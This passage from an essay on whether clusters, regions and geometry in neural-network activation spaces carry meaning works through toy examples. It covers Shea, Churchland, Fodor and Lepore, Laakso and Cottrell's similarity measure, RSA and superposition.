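Clusters are groups of nearby points, so they affect the network's processing only if distance does. Shea argues that points close together in a hidden layer are similar starting points for the next layer, whatever the weights. He also claims that only closeness ensures similar treatment. We can test both claims on the two-unit sonar network from the earlier examples, which has a score of 10(x - y - 0.1) and outputs "mine" when x - y is greater than 0.1.

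| Pair of points | Distance apart | Scores | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1) | 0.42 | 4 and 4 | mine, mine |
| (0.58, 0.5) and (0.62, 0.5) | 0.04 | -0.2 and 0.2 | rock, mine |

The points in the top row are about ten times as far apart as those in the bottom row, but the network gives the same outputs for both rows. The readout depends only on x - y, so moving a point by the same amount along both axes doesn't change the output. Larger layers have many more directions like this. With ten categories and a linear readout, at most nine independent directions can affect which category scores highest, so a last hidden layer of 768 units has at least 759 that can't.

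These examples refute the idea that closeness and similar treatment are the same thing. They also show that a trained network can treat points alike without bringing them together. Shea grants that particular weights can draw distant points together in the next layer, and he may be claiming only that closeness is the one guarantee of similar treatment that holds for all weights. But a trained network's weights are fixed and are part of how it works, so an explanation of its success can use them and doesn't need a guarantee that would also hold for other weights.

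With this readout, points that are close together get similar scores, even when their outputs differ. The points in the bottom row get opposite outputs, but their scores differ by only 0.4, and their probabilities of "mine" are 0.45 and 0.55. The scores of any two points differ by at most 14.1 times the distance between them, though larger weights would raise that limit.

The limit can also become very loose when several layers separate the points from the output, because points that start close together can end up far apart. Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) proved in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* that in networks with sufficiently large random weights, the expected length of a curve of inputs grows exponentially as it passes through the layers. If each layer stretched the curve by a factor of 1.5, it would be about 58 times longer after ten layers.

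Shea anticipated that the same distance might matter more in some parts of the space than in others. He suggested measuring how much a small movement changes the next layer's response, then using this to split or merge clusters. In the sonar network, this would place each echo on a single line at x - y. The mines would be at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the rocks at -0.4, -0.4 and -0.7, so the two groups would remain. The distance between (0.9, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.1) would be zero, because x - y is 0.5 for both. Measuring distance this way also removes the arbitrariness that Armenta described, at least in the last hidden layer, because doubling a unit's activation and halving its readout weight leaves every position on the line unchanged.

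However, the more closely clusters follow the readout, the less they explain. Suppose a new mine echo lands at (0.6, 0.1). It is 0.28 from the mine prototype, twice as far as any recorded mine echo, so an analyst could reasonably place it outside the cluster. The network still classifies it correctly, with a confidence of 0.982. Only the decision region accounts for this, but that region is just where the network classifies echoes as mines, so citing it hardly explains the result. Clusters in earlier layers could be more informative, since they may reveal a distinction the network makes on the way to its answer.

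### Changing the activation vector

Moving a vector from one region towards another and watching the output tests more directly whether the network uses the difference between them. In the sonar network, the difference between the mine and rock prototypes is (0.6, -0.4). Adding this to an echo's activation vector raises x - y by 1, which is enough to make the network classify all three rock echoes as mines. Subtracting it makes the network classify all three mine echoes as rocks. Adding half the difference isn't quite enough to change the classification of any rock echo.

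Suppose loud mine echoes cluster around (0.9, 0.4) and quiet ones around (0.6, 0.1). A probe could tell the two clusters apart perfectly. But the difference between their centers is (0.3, 0.3), and adding any multiple of it to a point leaves every output unchanged. The clusters correlate with loudness, but the network doesn't use loudness to classify the echoes.

Lampinen and colleagues ran this kind of test on a network trained on two tasks. The easy task was to report one input value, and the hard one was to report whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. Each task had its own output, and the network performed both perfectly on new inputs. For each feature, the researchers estimated the average activation pattern when it was present and when it was absent, and took the difference. Then they added or subtracted multiples of this difference across the whole test set.

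Moving along the easy difference could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input, without changing any answer about the hard feature. Moving along the hard difference reversed the hard answers, and changed the easy ones only when the move was extremely large. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that each pattern they identified is enough to change the output and is specific to its feature.

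With a linear readout, much of this result follows from the network's accuracy, because the score of a group's mean vector equals the group's mean score. If inputs with the easy feature score higher on average on the easy output than inputs without it, then a large enough step along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors must reverse any answer about the easy feature. The step's effect on the hard score is proportional to the difference in average hard score between the same two groups. We expect that difference to be close to zero because the two features were statistically independent. The experiment would be more informative several layers earlier, where the output for a mean vector need not equal the group's mean output.

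Shea proposed removing a direction instead of adding one, by subtracting from every activation vector its component in the direction of one cluster. If the cluster is a representational vehicle, the network should then do no better than chance on the inputs in that cluster and remain mostly unimpaired on the rest. If an animal's vector combined components for "hairy", "pet" and "docile", removing the "hairy" component should make the network treat the animal as only a pet and docile.

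In the sonar network, removing the mine prototype's direction makes the network call two of the three mine echoes rocks and leaves all the rocks correct, much as Shea would predict. But removing the rock prototype's direction changes only one of the three rock echoes. When both units are at zero, x - y is also zero, so the network outputs "rock" for any vector that has lost most of its length. The smaller effect therefore doesn't show that the rock cluster matters less. Erasing only the difference between the prototypes moves both of them to their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and the network then calls all six echoes rocks. An analyst who tested only rock echoes would wrongly conclude that the difference had no role.

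Tests of this kind can also miss relevant features. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually choose what to change by first looking for clusters or strong directions in the data. If that search overlooks a feature, no one tests it. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of others, making that feature look like the only cause of a behaviour when it is one of several. They recommend first describing what the system does as completely as possible, then looking for what inside it accounts for each part of that behaviour.

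### Features that dominate the geometry

A search based on geometry can overlook an entire feature that a network computes. In the last hidden layer of the network with the easy and hard tasks, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors and the hard feature for about 5 per cent. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the vectors along the two directions in which they varied most, the points formed two clusters that matched the easy feature exactly. The hard feature had no visible effect on the plot, although the network computed it without error.

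If a feature is present in half the inputs, the variance it accounts for is proportional to the squared distance between the means for "present" and "absent". If an easy feature accounts for ten times as much variance as a hard one, its means are therefore about 3.2 times as far apart. A readout can compensate by giving the hard feature larger weights. Suppose the easy feature puts a point at either -1.6 or 1.6 on one axis, and the hard feature puts it at either -0.5 or 0.5 on another. With weights of 1 and 3.2, both scores are either -1.6 or 1.6, so the network predicts both features with equal confidence.

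Clustering these four points would give a misleading tree. Average linkage first joins the points that differ only in the hard feature, at a height of 1, and then joins the two pairs at about 3.3. This makes the hard feature look like a subdivision of the easy one, as "robin" is of "bird", even though the two features are independent and have equal roles in the output. The levels of the tree reflect only how far each feature moves the points.

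The difference in scale has some effect on how the network behaves. Lampinen and colleagues found that reversing the hard answers took much smaller changes to the activation vectors than reversing the easy ones, and suggest that this could make the hard feature less robust to disturbance. In the four-point example, a push of just over 0.5 reverses the hard answer, while the easy one takes more than 1.6.

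Part of the imbalance arises because the network learns the easy feature first, and the variance due to that feature keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but didn't disappear.

The other part arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. It can compute exclusive-or, for example, as "at least one of the two, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods use different intermediate steps, so they produce different activation patterns. To allow for them, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance due to every possible combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature. This alone left a large gap, which disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first. Much of the variance that had seemed missing was in the steps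 used to compute the feature. Inputs with a hard feature may therefore be spread over several clusters, which would make their overall mean a poor prototype for understanding how the network detects the feature.

The variance a feature accounts for also depends on how common it is. Features present in 10 per cent of the training inputs accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50 per cent. The bias reversed in some ResNet image networks, where an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. The largest gap between clusters therefore doesn't reliably indicate even which feature was easiest to learn.

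A system can process information about a category without having an obvious cluster for it. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, a method for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it first. The result of each step, once decrypted, matches the result of the same step on the original data. The system can therefore use a category throughout its computation, even though its internal states are deliberately hard to read. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficient computation may be one reason neural networks tend to have more readable states.

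### The regions that rectified units create

A network of rectified linear units also divides its input space into linear regions, without clustering or a choice of distance. These regions are the convex pieces from Hein and colleagues' proof about unfamiliar inputs. All inputs in a region turn on exactly the same units, and Raghu and colleagues call this combination of on and off units an activation pattern.

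A network that computes exclusive-or shows why linear regions aren't categories. Its two hidden units have activations max(0, x + y) and max(0, x + y - 1), and it outputs "yes" when the first minus twice the second is greater than 0.5. This is correct for all four combinations of 0 and 1. The second unit switches on at the line x + y = 1, which divides the square of inputs between 0 and 1 into two linear regions.

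| Input | Second unit | First minus twice the second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | off | 0.2 | no |
| (0.5, 0.4) | off | 0.9 | yes |
| (0.6, 0.6) | on | 0.8 | yes |
| (0.9, 0.9) | on | 0.2 | no |

The inputs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4) are in the same linear region but get different answers, and (0.5, 0.4) gets the same answer as (0.6, 0.6), which is in a different region. The formula for the score changes at the switching line, but the network's answer changes at x + y = 0.5 and x + y = 1.5.

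Larger networks can have many linear regions. If the sonar network with 60 inputs and 24 hidden units used rectified units, almost any weights would allow all 2^24, or about 16.8 million, activation patterns, though some patterns might require inputs outside the range from 0 to 1. The 208 recorded echoes could occupy at most 208 of these regions, and the network has only two categories. For m inputs and n hidden layers of k units each, Raghu and colleagues proved that the number of regions grows no faster than k^(mn), so doubling the number of layers squares this limit. Specially chosen weights can approach the limit, but a trained network may have far fewer regions.

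Linear regions can also be small compared with the differences between examples of a category. Raghu and colleagues followed a curved path between handwritten digits and counted how often units switched between linear pieces of their activation function. The count grew exponentially with the number of layers, so in a deep network such a path crosses many regions, each covering only a short stretch of the path. They saw this growth most clearly in networks with random weights and units whose activation is bounded above and below, so the figures for trained rectified networks could be quite different. Some linear regions, however, are infinitely large, as Hein and colleagues' proof requires.

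Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, suggest that we can understand the layers' divisions of the input space as "a hierarchy of concepts". The first layer divides the space into regions, and each later layer divides those regions further. Random weights also produce nested regions, so the nesting is not evidence that a network has learned any concepts. Shea's rule for content requires the inputs in a region to share a property relevant to the task, and the inputs in a linear region need not share one. Villani and McBurney also prove that a decision tree with one leaf for each linear region can reproduce a rectified network's output exactly. Such a tree describes the network's computation correctly, but a single category may be spread over millions of its leaves.

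## Do networks with the same geometry share the same concepts?

Two sonar networks that start from different random weights will almost never produce the same activation vector for the same echo, and they may have different numbers of hidden units. If a region represents mines in one network, it is therefore hard to tell whether any region in the other does too. Churchland held that people with different brains can share concepts, so he needed a way to tell when regions in different networks represent the same thing. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that he didn't have one.

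### The problem of matching dimensions

In his early work, Churchland treated each axis of an activation space as standing for a property. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) reproduces Churchland's drawing of a colour space in which each axis codes for a range of wavelengths. A colour concept is a position in this space, and two people have similar concepts if theirs occupy similar positions.

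Fodor and Lepore replied in their 1992 book *Holism* that this works only if both people have the same space, which requires the same dimensions. Since the dimensions stand for properties, someone has to say when a dimension in one head stands for the same property as a dimension in another, which is "just the old semantic identity problem back again". Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, raised this challenge for networks, asking what would show that two networks with different weights and different numbers of units represent their inputs in the same way.

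Fodor and Lepore also accused Churchland of semantic holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. On this view, what someone means by "dog" depends on what they mean by "lightbulb". Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication, language learning and scientific progress impossible, presumably because no two people agree about everything.

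In a 1998 paper, Churchland stopped relying on the axes. In a passage that Shea quotes, he wrote that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points in the space, and from its causal relations to "stable and objective macrofeatures of the external environment". Townsend explains how he pictured this. Suppose two networks sort faces into four families, the Hatfields, Andersons, Wilsons and McCoys. Joining the four prototype points with lines gives a solid in each space, and the networks represent the families in the same way if one solid can be turned and moved to match the other. Churchland also gave a formula for the match:

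similarity = 1 - average of |AB - A'B'| / (AB + A'B'),

where AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network and A'B' is the distance between the same two in the other. For evidence, however, he turned to a different measure.

### Comparing distances

Aarre Laakso, a philosopher, developed that measure with Garrison Cottrell, whose face network Churchland had already made well known. They feed the same inputs to both networks and calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation vectors in each network's hidden layer. For m inputs, this gives m(m - 1)/2 distances per network. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between the two lists of distances. They had considered comparing cluster trees instead, but knew of no rigorous way to measure how similar two trees are.

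Suppose a network with two hidden units places red at (0.1, 0.1), yellow at (0.4, 0.1) and blue at (0.1, 0.5). The distances are 0.3 between red and yellow, 0.4 between red and blue, and 0.5 between yellow and blue. A network with three hidden units places red at (0.1, 0.1, 0.5), yellow at (0.1, 0.7, 0.5) and blue at (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), so the same distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. No unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other, but each distance in the second network is twice that in the first, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. The table adds two more networks and shows Churchland's formula for comparison.

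| Network | Red–yellow | Red–blue | Yellow–blue | Correlation with network 1 | Churchland's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | -1 | 0.83 |

Churchland's formula lowers network 2's score because its triangle is larger, although the triangle has the same shape as network 1's. It also gives a high score to network 4, in which the closest pair of colours has become the farthest apart. Townsend compared the two measures on other examples, found that they can disagree, and preferred the correlation as more sensitive to the structure that matters.

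The correlation can also mislead, because two arrangements can have a perfect score without having the same shape. Adding the same amount to every distance alters the shape but leaves the correlation unchanged. In network 3, for example, the triangle's widest angle is about 72 degrees, while the triangle in network 1 has a right angle.

### The colour networks

Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had 61 readings of the light at different wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. In their first experiment, they coded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different senses:

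- The "real" code used 12 of the readings, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- The binary code wrote each of those 12 readings as eight binary digits, which gave 96 inputs.
- The Gaussian code turned each reading into a bump of activity across five input units.
- The sequential code ignored the readings, numbered the samples from 1 to 627 and used the three digits as three inputs.

The sequential code still carried some colour information because the samples were grouped by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. For each code, Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks, each with three hidden units and different starting weights.

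The second experiment used all 61 readings for the real code, kept a version of the sequential code, and varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The table gives the correlations for the other networks and for those in the first experiment.

| Hidden layers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same code, three units, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
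| Real, binary and Gaussian codes with one another, three units | above 0.8 |
| Same code, three to ten units | 0.93 on average |
| Real code, five units, ten different starts | 0.93 on average |
| Sequential code, five units, ten different starts | 0.94 on average |
| Real code with sequential code, second experiment | about 0.3 |

These networks did not just copy their inputs. In the second experiment, distances in the hidden layer correlated only weakly with distances between the inputs, averaging 0.23 for the real code and 0.33 for the sequential code. Networks with the same code and task thus reached similar arrangements from different starting points and with different numbers of units. This is a clear success on Fodor and Lepore's question about comparing spaces of different dimensions.

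The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with each other before any training, so they already represented the colours in much the same way. The binary inputs had a correlation of about 0.6 with both, so the rise to above 0.8 in the hidden layer is stronger evidence. Only the sequential code, which doesn't carry the same physical readings as the others, was really different. Its networks matched the others somewhat less well in the first experiment and poorly in the second, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. They conclude that individuals with different sense organs may represent the world in similar ways. Their results support this for the codes that share physical readings, but barely for the sequential code.

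There is also a reason to expect high correlations whenever two networks learn the same categories. Suppose each network puts every sample exactly on its category's mean, and the distances between the means average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose also that the categories that lie close together in one network have nothing to do with those that lie close together in the other. With five equally large categories, about a fifth of all pairs of samples belong to the same category and are at distance 0 in both networks. The correlation over all pairs is then

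0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.83,

where 0.16 is the variance due to the difference between same-category and other pairs, and the second term is the variance among the distances between means. One network could put red next to yellow and the other red next to blue, and they would still get 0.83. If the standard deviation were 0.1, they would get 0.95, which is higher than any average that Laakso and Cottrell report. In the extreme case of neural collapse, where all the means are equally far apart, any two networks would get 1.

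### Faces that match overall but not in their arrangement

Townsend repeated the colour experiments with similar results, then tested whether the measure detects how the categories are arranged. For this test, Townsend trained networks to identify people in two collections of photographs, CAFE (ten people, eight pictures each) and Yale (fifteen people, eleven pictures each). Townsend compared all the points, as Laakso and Cottrell had done, then only the prototype points (one per person), and then only the points within each person's category.

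| Points compared | 80 hidden units, CAFE | 80 hidden units, Yale | 5 to 25 hidden units, CAFE | 5 to 25 hidden units, Yale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All points | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Prototype points | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Points within each category | 0.66 | 0.87 | below 0.1 | 0.23 |

The smaller networks look similar on the original measure, but their arrangements of the prototypes are almost unrelated. They have little in common beyond grouping photographs of the same person together. Across the whole study, the networks were still between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on new photographs. It isn't surprising that they could do this without a shared arrangement, since each person had a separate output unit and nothing in the task rewarded a network for placing people who look alike close together.

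It is less clear why the larger networks agreed about the prototypes. A large layer with random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs, so the arrangement of prototypes in these networks may reflect the distances between the photographs. Measuring the networks before training would test this. The comparison between large and small networks is also uneven, because the smaller networks had 21 different layer sizes and the larger ones all had the same size.

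For colours, Townsend found consistent arrangements that depended on the task and matched the structure of people's colour judgements. Churchland's idea that similar training produces similar geometry therefore holds better for some tasks than for others. The small face networks are a problem for his view because, if concepts depend on the relative positions of prototypes, two networks that recognise the same ten people equally well have quite different concepts of them.

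### What similarity of meaning cannot do

Churchland's critics Fodor and Lepore (1999) argue in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* that even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning could not serve as a theory of meaning.

They begin with truth, arguing that a theory of meaning should tell us that "Nixon is dead" is true exactly when Nixon is dead. If we know only that "dead" expresses something similar to being dead, the sentence might be true when Nixon is alive but in a coma on his deathbed. Settling for rough truth doesn't help, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

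Their next argument concerns compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts. "Brown" has to contribute the same thing to "brown dog" as to "brown cat", and similarity can't guarantee this, because things can be similar in different respects. Cats resemble leopards in being felines, and leopards resemble explosions in being dangerous, but nothing in the meaning of "the explosion caused a lot of damage" resembles the meaning of "cat". This is also a problem for translation. A language has infinitely many sentences, so a translator must build them by rules from a finite vocabulary, and combining similar words by those rules may not produce similar sentences.

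Finally, we explain what people do by what they want and believe. Someone who wants a diamond and believes they can get one only at a certain shop will try to go there. The explanation fails if the belief is about an imitation diamond instead, however closely it resembles a real one. Fodor and Lepore add that a landscape with a hungry tiger in it can look much like one without, and that minds exist partly to tell such situations apart.

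A defender of Churchland can partly answer the argument about truth. Distances in a layer come in degrees, but decision regions divide the layer into definite categories, so the sonar network can classify one echo as a rock and another as a mine even when the two land almost on the same spot. If its "mine" region represents mines, each classification is either right or wrong. But this answer relies on what the region represents rather than on similarity, and it doesn't address the argument from compositionality. A single classification has no parts that could recur in another, as "brown" recurs in different expressions. Fodor and Lepore expect Churchland to say that he wants to replace the traditional problems about meaning as well as the traditional answers, but they see little point in giving up known problems for ones he hasn't specified.

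### Brain states and meanings

In the second half of *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore deny that Churchland has a measure of meaning at all. They distinguish a neural space, whose axes are units or neurons, from a semantic space, whose axes are properties such as hardness or weight. Laakso and Cottrell's measure compares neural spaces. It helps explain how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states, which Fodor and Lepore liken to asking how valves and transistors can both be amplifiers. To reach a conclusion about meaning, Churchland must also argue that similar states in different brains have similar contents.

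Laakso and Cottrell could match points between two networks only because they knew which colour sample had produced each point. Churchland thought that two shapes could usually be matched in only one way, which would make such labels unnecessary. This fails for strongly collapsed networks. If ten categories are all equally far apart, each of the 3,628,800 ways of pairing them between two networks matches the distances perfectly, including those that pair dogs with lorries. Even a unique match would show only which points correspond, not that either of them represents dogs.

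The second part of Churchland's 1998 account uses a point's causal relations to the world to explain what the point represents. Fodor and Lepore object that this makes the geometry unnecessary. If red things give a representation of red its content by causing it, dogs could do the same for a representation of dogs, and the distance between that representation and the one for cats wouldn't matter. This seems to me their most serious objection, because Churchland's best answer to what a point represents doesn't use its position relative to other points.

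Another of their arguments is less successful. They imagine two people who place rocks at the same point on three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight. The second person also has a fourth dimension, on which rocks are more animate than turtles. They read Churchland as committed to saying that the two people share the concept of a rock, because one space fits inside the other. But Laakso and Cottrell's measure uses all the distances in both spaces, so it can detect such a difference. If we add a third unit to network 1 of the colour example, with a value of 0.6 for blue and 0 for red and yellow, its correlation with the original falls from 1 to 0.92.

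The measure can't determine whether 0.92 is high enough to count as the same concept. Fodor and Lepore raise this problem with two people who agree about Nebraska, except that one also has a belief about how far it is from Guadalajara. Any difference in belief could change some of the distances in the geometry, so Churchland's account remains holistic. It replaces the question of whether two people share a concept with the question of how similar their concepts are, and the geometry doesn't determine how much similarity communication requires.

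### Shea's reply

Shea defends the programme by attributing content to clusters rather than to individual units. Two layers of different sizes can then have the same contents if they group the same inputs in the same way, as the colour networks do. This is a good reply to the original challenge about dimensions.

He also answers their complaint that similarity of content makes no sense without identity of content. He agrees with the principle but sees no conflict with it, because on Laakso and Cottrell's measure identity is the limiting case, a correlation of 1. This would occur if two identical networks had the same starting weights and received the same training in the same order. Such a case would be very rare in practice, but it is coherent.

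On Shea's own theory, identical content could be more common. A cluster's content depends on a property that its inputs share, so two clusters can have the same content even if their neighbours lie in different places. If two networks trained on the same samples and give the same outputs, he therefore treats a high correlation as sufficient but not necessary for shared content. He can also accept the philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón's objection that networks might arrange the same contents differently and so have a low correlation. On Shea's account, Townsend's small face networks can share the concept of each person even though their arrangements are unrelated.

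In this reply, the distances between points help to pick out the clusters, but the distances between clusters no longer contribute to what the clusters mean. That gives up the distinctive part of Churchland's 1998 claim, that a point's position relative to all the others helps to determine its content. The reply does help with the argument about truth, since a cluster that represents metal cylinders misrepresents a rock. But Shea acknowledges that his theory can't account for conceptual thought and doesn't make networks fully compositional. Fodor and Lepore's arguments about compositionality, translation and explanation by belief and desire therefore still count against any attempt to extend the theory from classifiers to people.

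### The same method in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when they compare a brain with a model, because they can't tell which unit of the model corresponds to which neuron. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a method, known as RSA, that takes the same approach as Laakso and Cottrell. Researchers show both systems the same pictures, record the activity, and build for each system a table of the distances between every pair of responses. They then correlate the two tables. RSA works across species, kinds of recording and artificial networks, and researchers can choose among several measures of distance and correlation.

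As *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, the table leaves out the roles of individual neurons. If researchers first rescale the responses so that noise is equal in all directions, the full table captures what information any linear readout could extract, but it doesn't show which of that information the rest of the system uses. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls the literature "hopelessly replete" with competing measures and describes centred kernel alignment as the usual choice in machine learning.

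Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) show in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that two systems can have a high similarity score without working in similar ways, though researchers often infer the one from the other. They built two artificial systems that receive the same inputs, each described by two features. In one system, the similarity of two responses depends on the straight-line distance between the inputs. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them. The first system maps the inputs into a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the second maps them onto a circle.

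The two systems had highly correlated geometries when the inputs were birds and bicycles, but the correlation was low when the same two systems were given dogs and aeroplanes. This may be because distance and angle both separate categories that lie in different directions from the origin, while only the first system can tell apart categories that lie in the same direction at different distances. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading agreement a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of inputs a modulation effect. They report that both also occur with recordings from real brains, and that the way common picture collections group their categories makes misleading scores likely.

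In the story of the camouflaged tanks, every tank in the original photographs appears in morning light. On those photographs, a network that detects tanks and another that detects morning light could have the same clusters at the same distances. But they would classify a new photograph of a tank in the afternoon differently. Their categories apply to different things, even though their geometries matched on every recorded case. Fodor and Lepore said a measure of similarity would miss this kind of difference.

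This also challenges Shea's claim that a high correlation is sufficient for shared content. He could restrict the claim to networks that also agree on new inputs, but then the geometry recorded during training would no longer be enough to establish shared content. Dujmović and colleagues argue that a system's geometry should not count as its representation at all, because psychologists and neuroscientists usually understand a representation as a relation between an internal state and something in the world. RSA can still be useful, but their results mean that researchers have to test it with inputs chosen to separate the features that two systems might be using.

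### Do large models converge?

The colour networks had at most ten hidden units and a single task. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that something similar happens in much larger models, whose geometries become more alike as the models improve, even across text and images, because they all learn from the same world. They tested this by giving image models pictures and language models the matching captions, then measuring how often an item had the same nearest neighbours in both spaces. Better language models matched the image models more closely. But the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment.

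In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to translate text vectors from one model's space into another's without any paired examples. Laakso and Cottrell had to know which colour had produced each point, but here the shapes of the two spaces were similar and irregular enough for the system to find the correspondence without such information. This supports Churchland's expectation that two shapes will usually match in only one way, at least for models that all learned from text. We still can't tell what the matched vectors are about unless we already know this for one of the models.

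Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the measures, because wider and deeper models can get higher similarity scores from their size alone. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those from shuffled pairings of the same items, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models of text and images still agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours were. That agreement is not enough for Churchland's account, which depends on a point's position relative to all the others. It may be enough for Shea's, because models that agree about neighbours could form much the same clusters.

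## Can regions describe a network that represents many things at once?

The sonar network sorts each echo into one of two categories, so a partition with two regions describes its answers completely. When a language model processes a word, its activation vector may represent the topic of the text, its syntax, its tone and a prediction of the next word. A partition puts that vector in exactly one region, so the partition can record all four only if every combination has its own region.

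### Counting regions and directions

Suppose a text can have or lack each of twenty independent properties, such as being formal, being about sport or being in the past tense. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a nearest-prototype partition needs a prototype point for each. Alternatively, each property could have a direction, a fixed vector that the network adds to the activation vector whenever the property is present. If the directions are at right angles, twenty of them produce a point for every combination. Twenty flat boundaries, one across each direction, then divide the space into one region per combination, so the regions don't have to be listed individually.

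*Representation Learning* (2012) argues that methods such as k-means need parameters or examples in proportion to the number of regions they distinguish. A distributed representation, in which many features can be active together, can distinguish exponentially more regions with the same number of parameters.

The difference matters most for combinations that nobody has recorded. An analyst with 100,000 texts would have no examples, and so no prototype point, for at least 90 per cent of the combinations. But about half of the texts would have any given property, which is plenty for estimating its direction. The analyst could then predict the vector for a new combination by adding directions. This works only if the effects of the properties add up. If formality moved the vector differently in texts about sport and texts about cooking, each topic would need its own direction for formality, and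 much of the advantage would disappear.

### More features than dimensions

The view that concepts are directions that add up is called the linear representation hypothesis. As Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, define it, an activation vector is a sum

h = z1 d1 + z2 d2 + ... + zc dc,

where each d is a feature's direction and each z is its strength. Only a few strengths differ from zero, the directions are nearly at right angles, and there are many more of them than the layer has units.

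A network uses superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this in a network that compresses a list of feature strengths x into a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to restore the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The columns of W are the features' directions. In one example, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When features were active less often, it represented more of them, with some interference between them.

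Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, as in a fully collapsed network with three categories. With b set to zero, the network restores the following strengths.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Activation vector | Restored strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | A 1, B 0, C 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | A 0.5, B 0.5, C 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | A 0, B 0, C 0 |

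The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because the ReLU removes the negative interference with the other two. When two features are active together, each comes back at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) examines a version in which all features are equally important. The features that the network represents can all be perpendicular only if they don't outnumber the units. If they do, some have to overlap, and the network may still leave other features out.

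Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that whether features exclude one another matters more than how rare they are. If the previous word is "the", for example, it cannot be any other word. They trained the same kind of network on 40 features in 12 dimensions, divided into two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. The features within each group overlapped, but every feature in one group was perpendicular to every feature in the other. A partition is well suited to mutually exclusive alternatives, so this result suggests that regions and directions could both help describe the same layer.

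### Recovering the directions

A sparse autoencoder tries to find the directions from recorded activation vectors alone. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write its training objective for an activation vector x as

minimise |x - zD|² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW).

The encoder weights W turn x into a list z of non-negative strengths. The rows of the dictionary D are directions of length 1, and zD is their sum weighted by z. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing x, and R(z) penalises the use of many features.

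Suppose a layer has two units, and the dictionary contains (1, 0) for questions, (0, 1) for texts about food and (0.6, 0.8) for questions about food. The activation vector (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2 times "question" plus 1.6 times "food" and 2 times "question about food". If R(z) is the sum of the strengths and λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the two features and 0.20 for the single one. The lowest loss, 0.1975, comes from using "question about food" alone at a strength of 1.95, which leaves a small error.

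The objective favours the combined feature even if the network made the vector by adding two separate features. A dictionary with such a feature for every common combination would be much like the long list of prototype points that the directions were supposed to replace.

Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 directions on DINOv2, an image model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. With eight active features allowed per image patch, it accounted for more than 88 per cent of the variance. But the directions were less evenly spread than the hypothesis implies. Many formed tight clusters, and some pairs were almost opposite, such as those for white and black shirts. Some features used for classification were active everywhere in a picture except on the object, so an analyst who looked only at the patches that most activate such a feature would see the background.

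### Halfway between two prototype points

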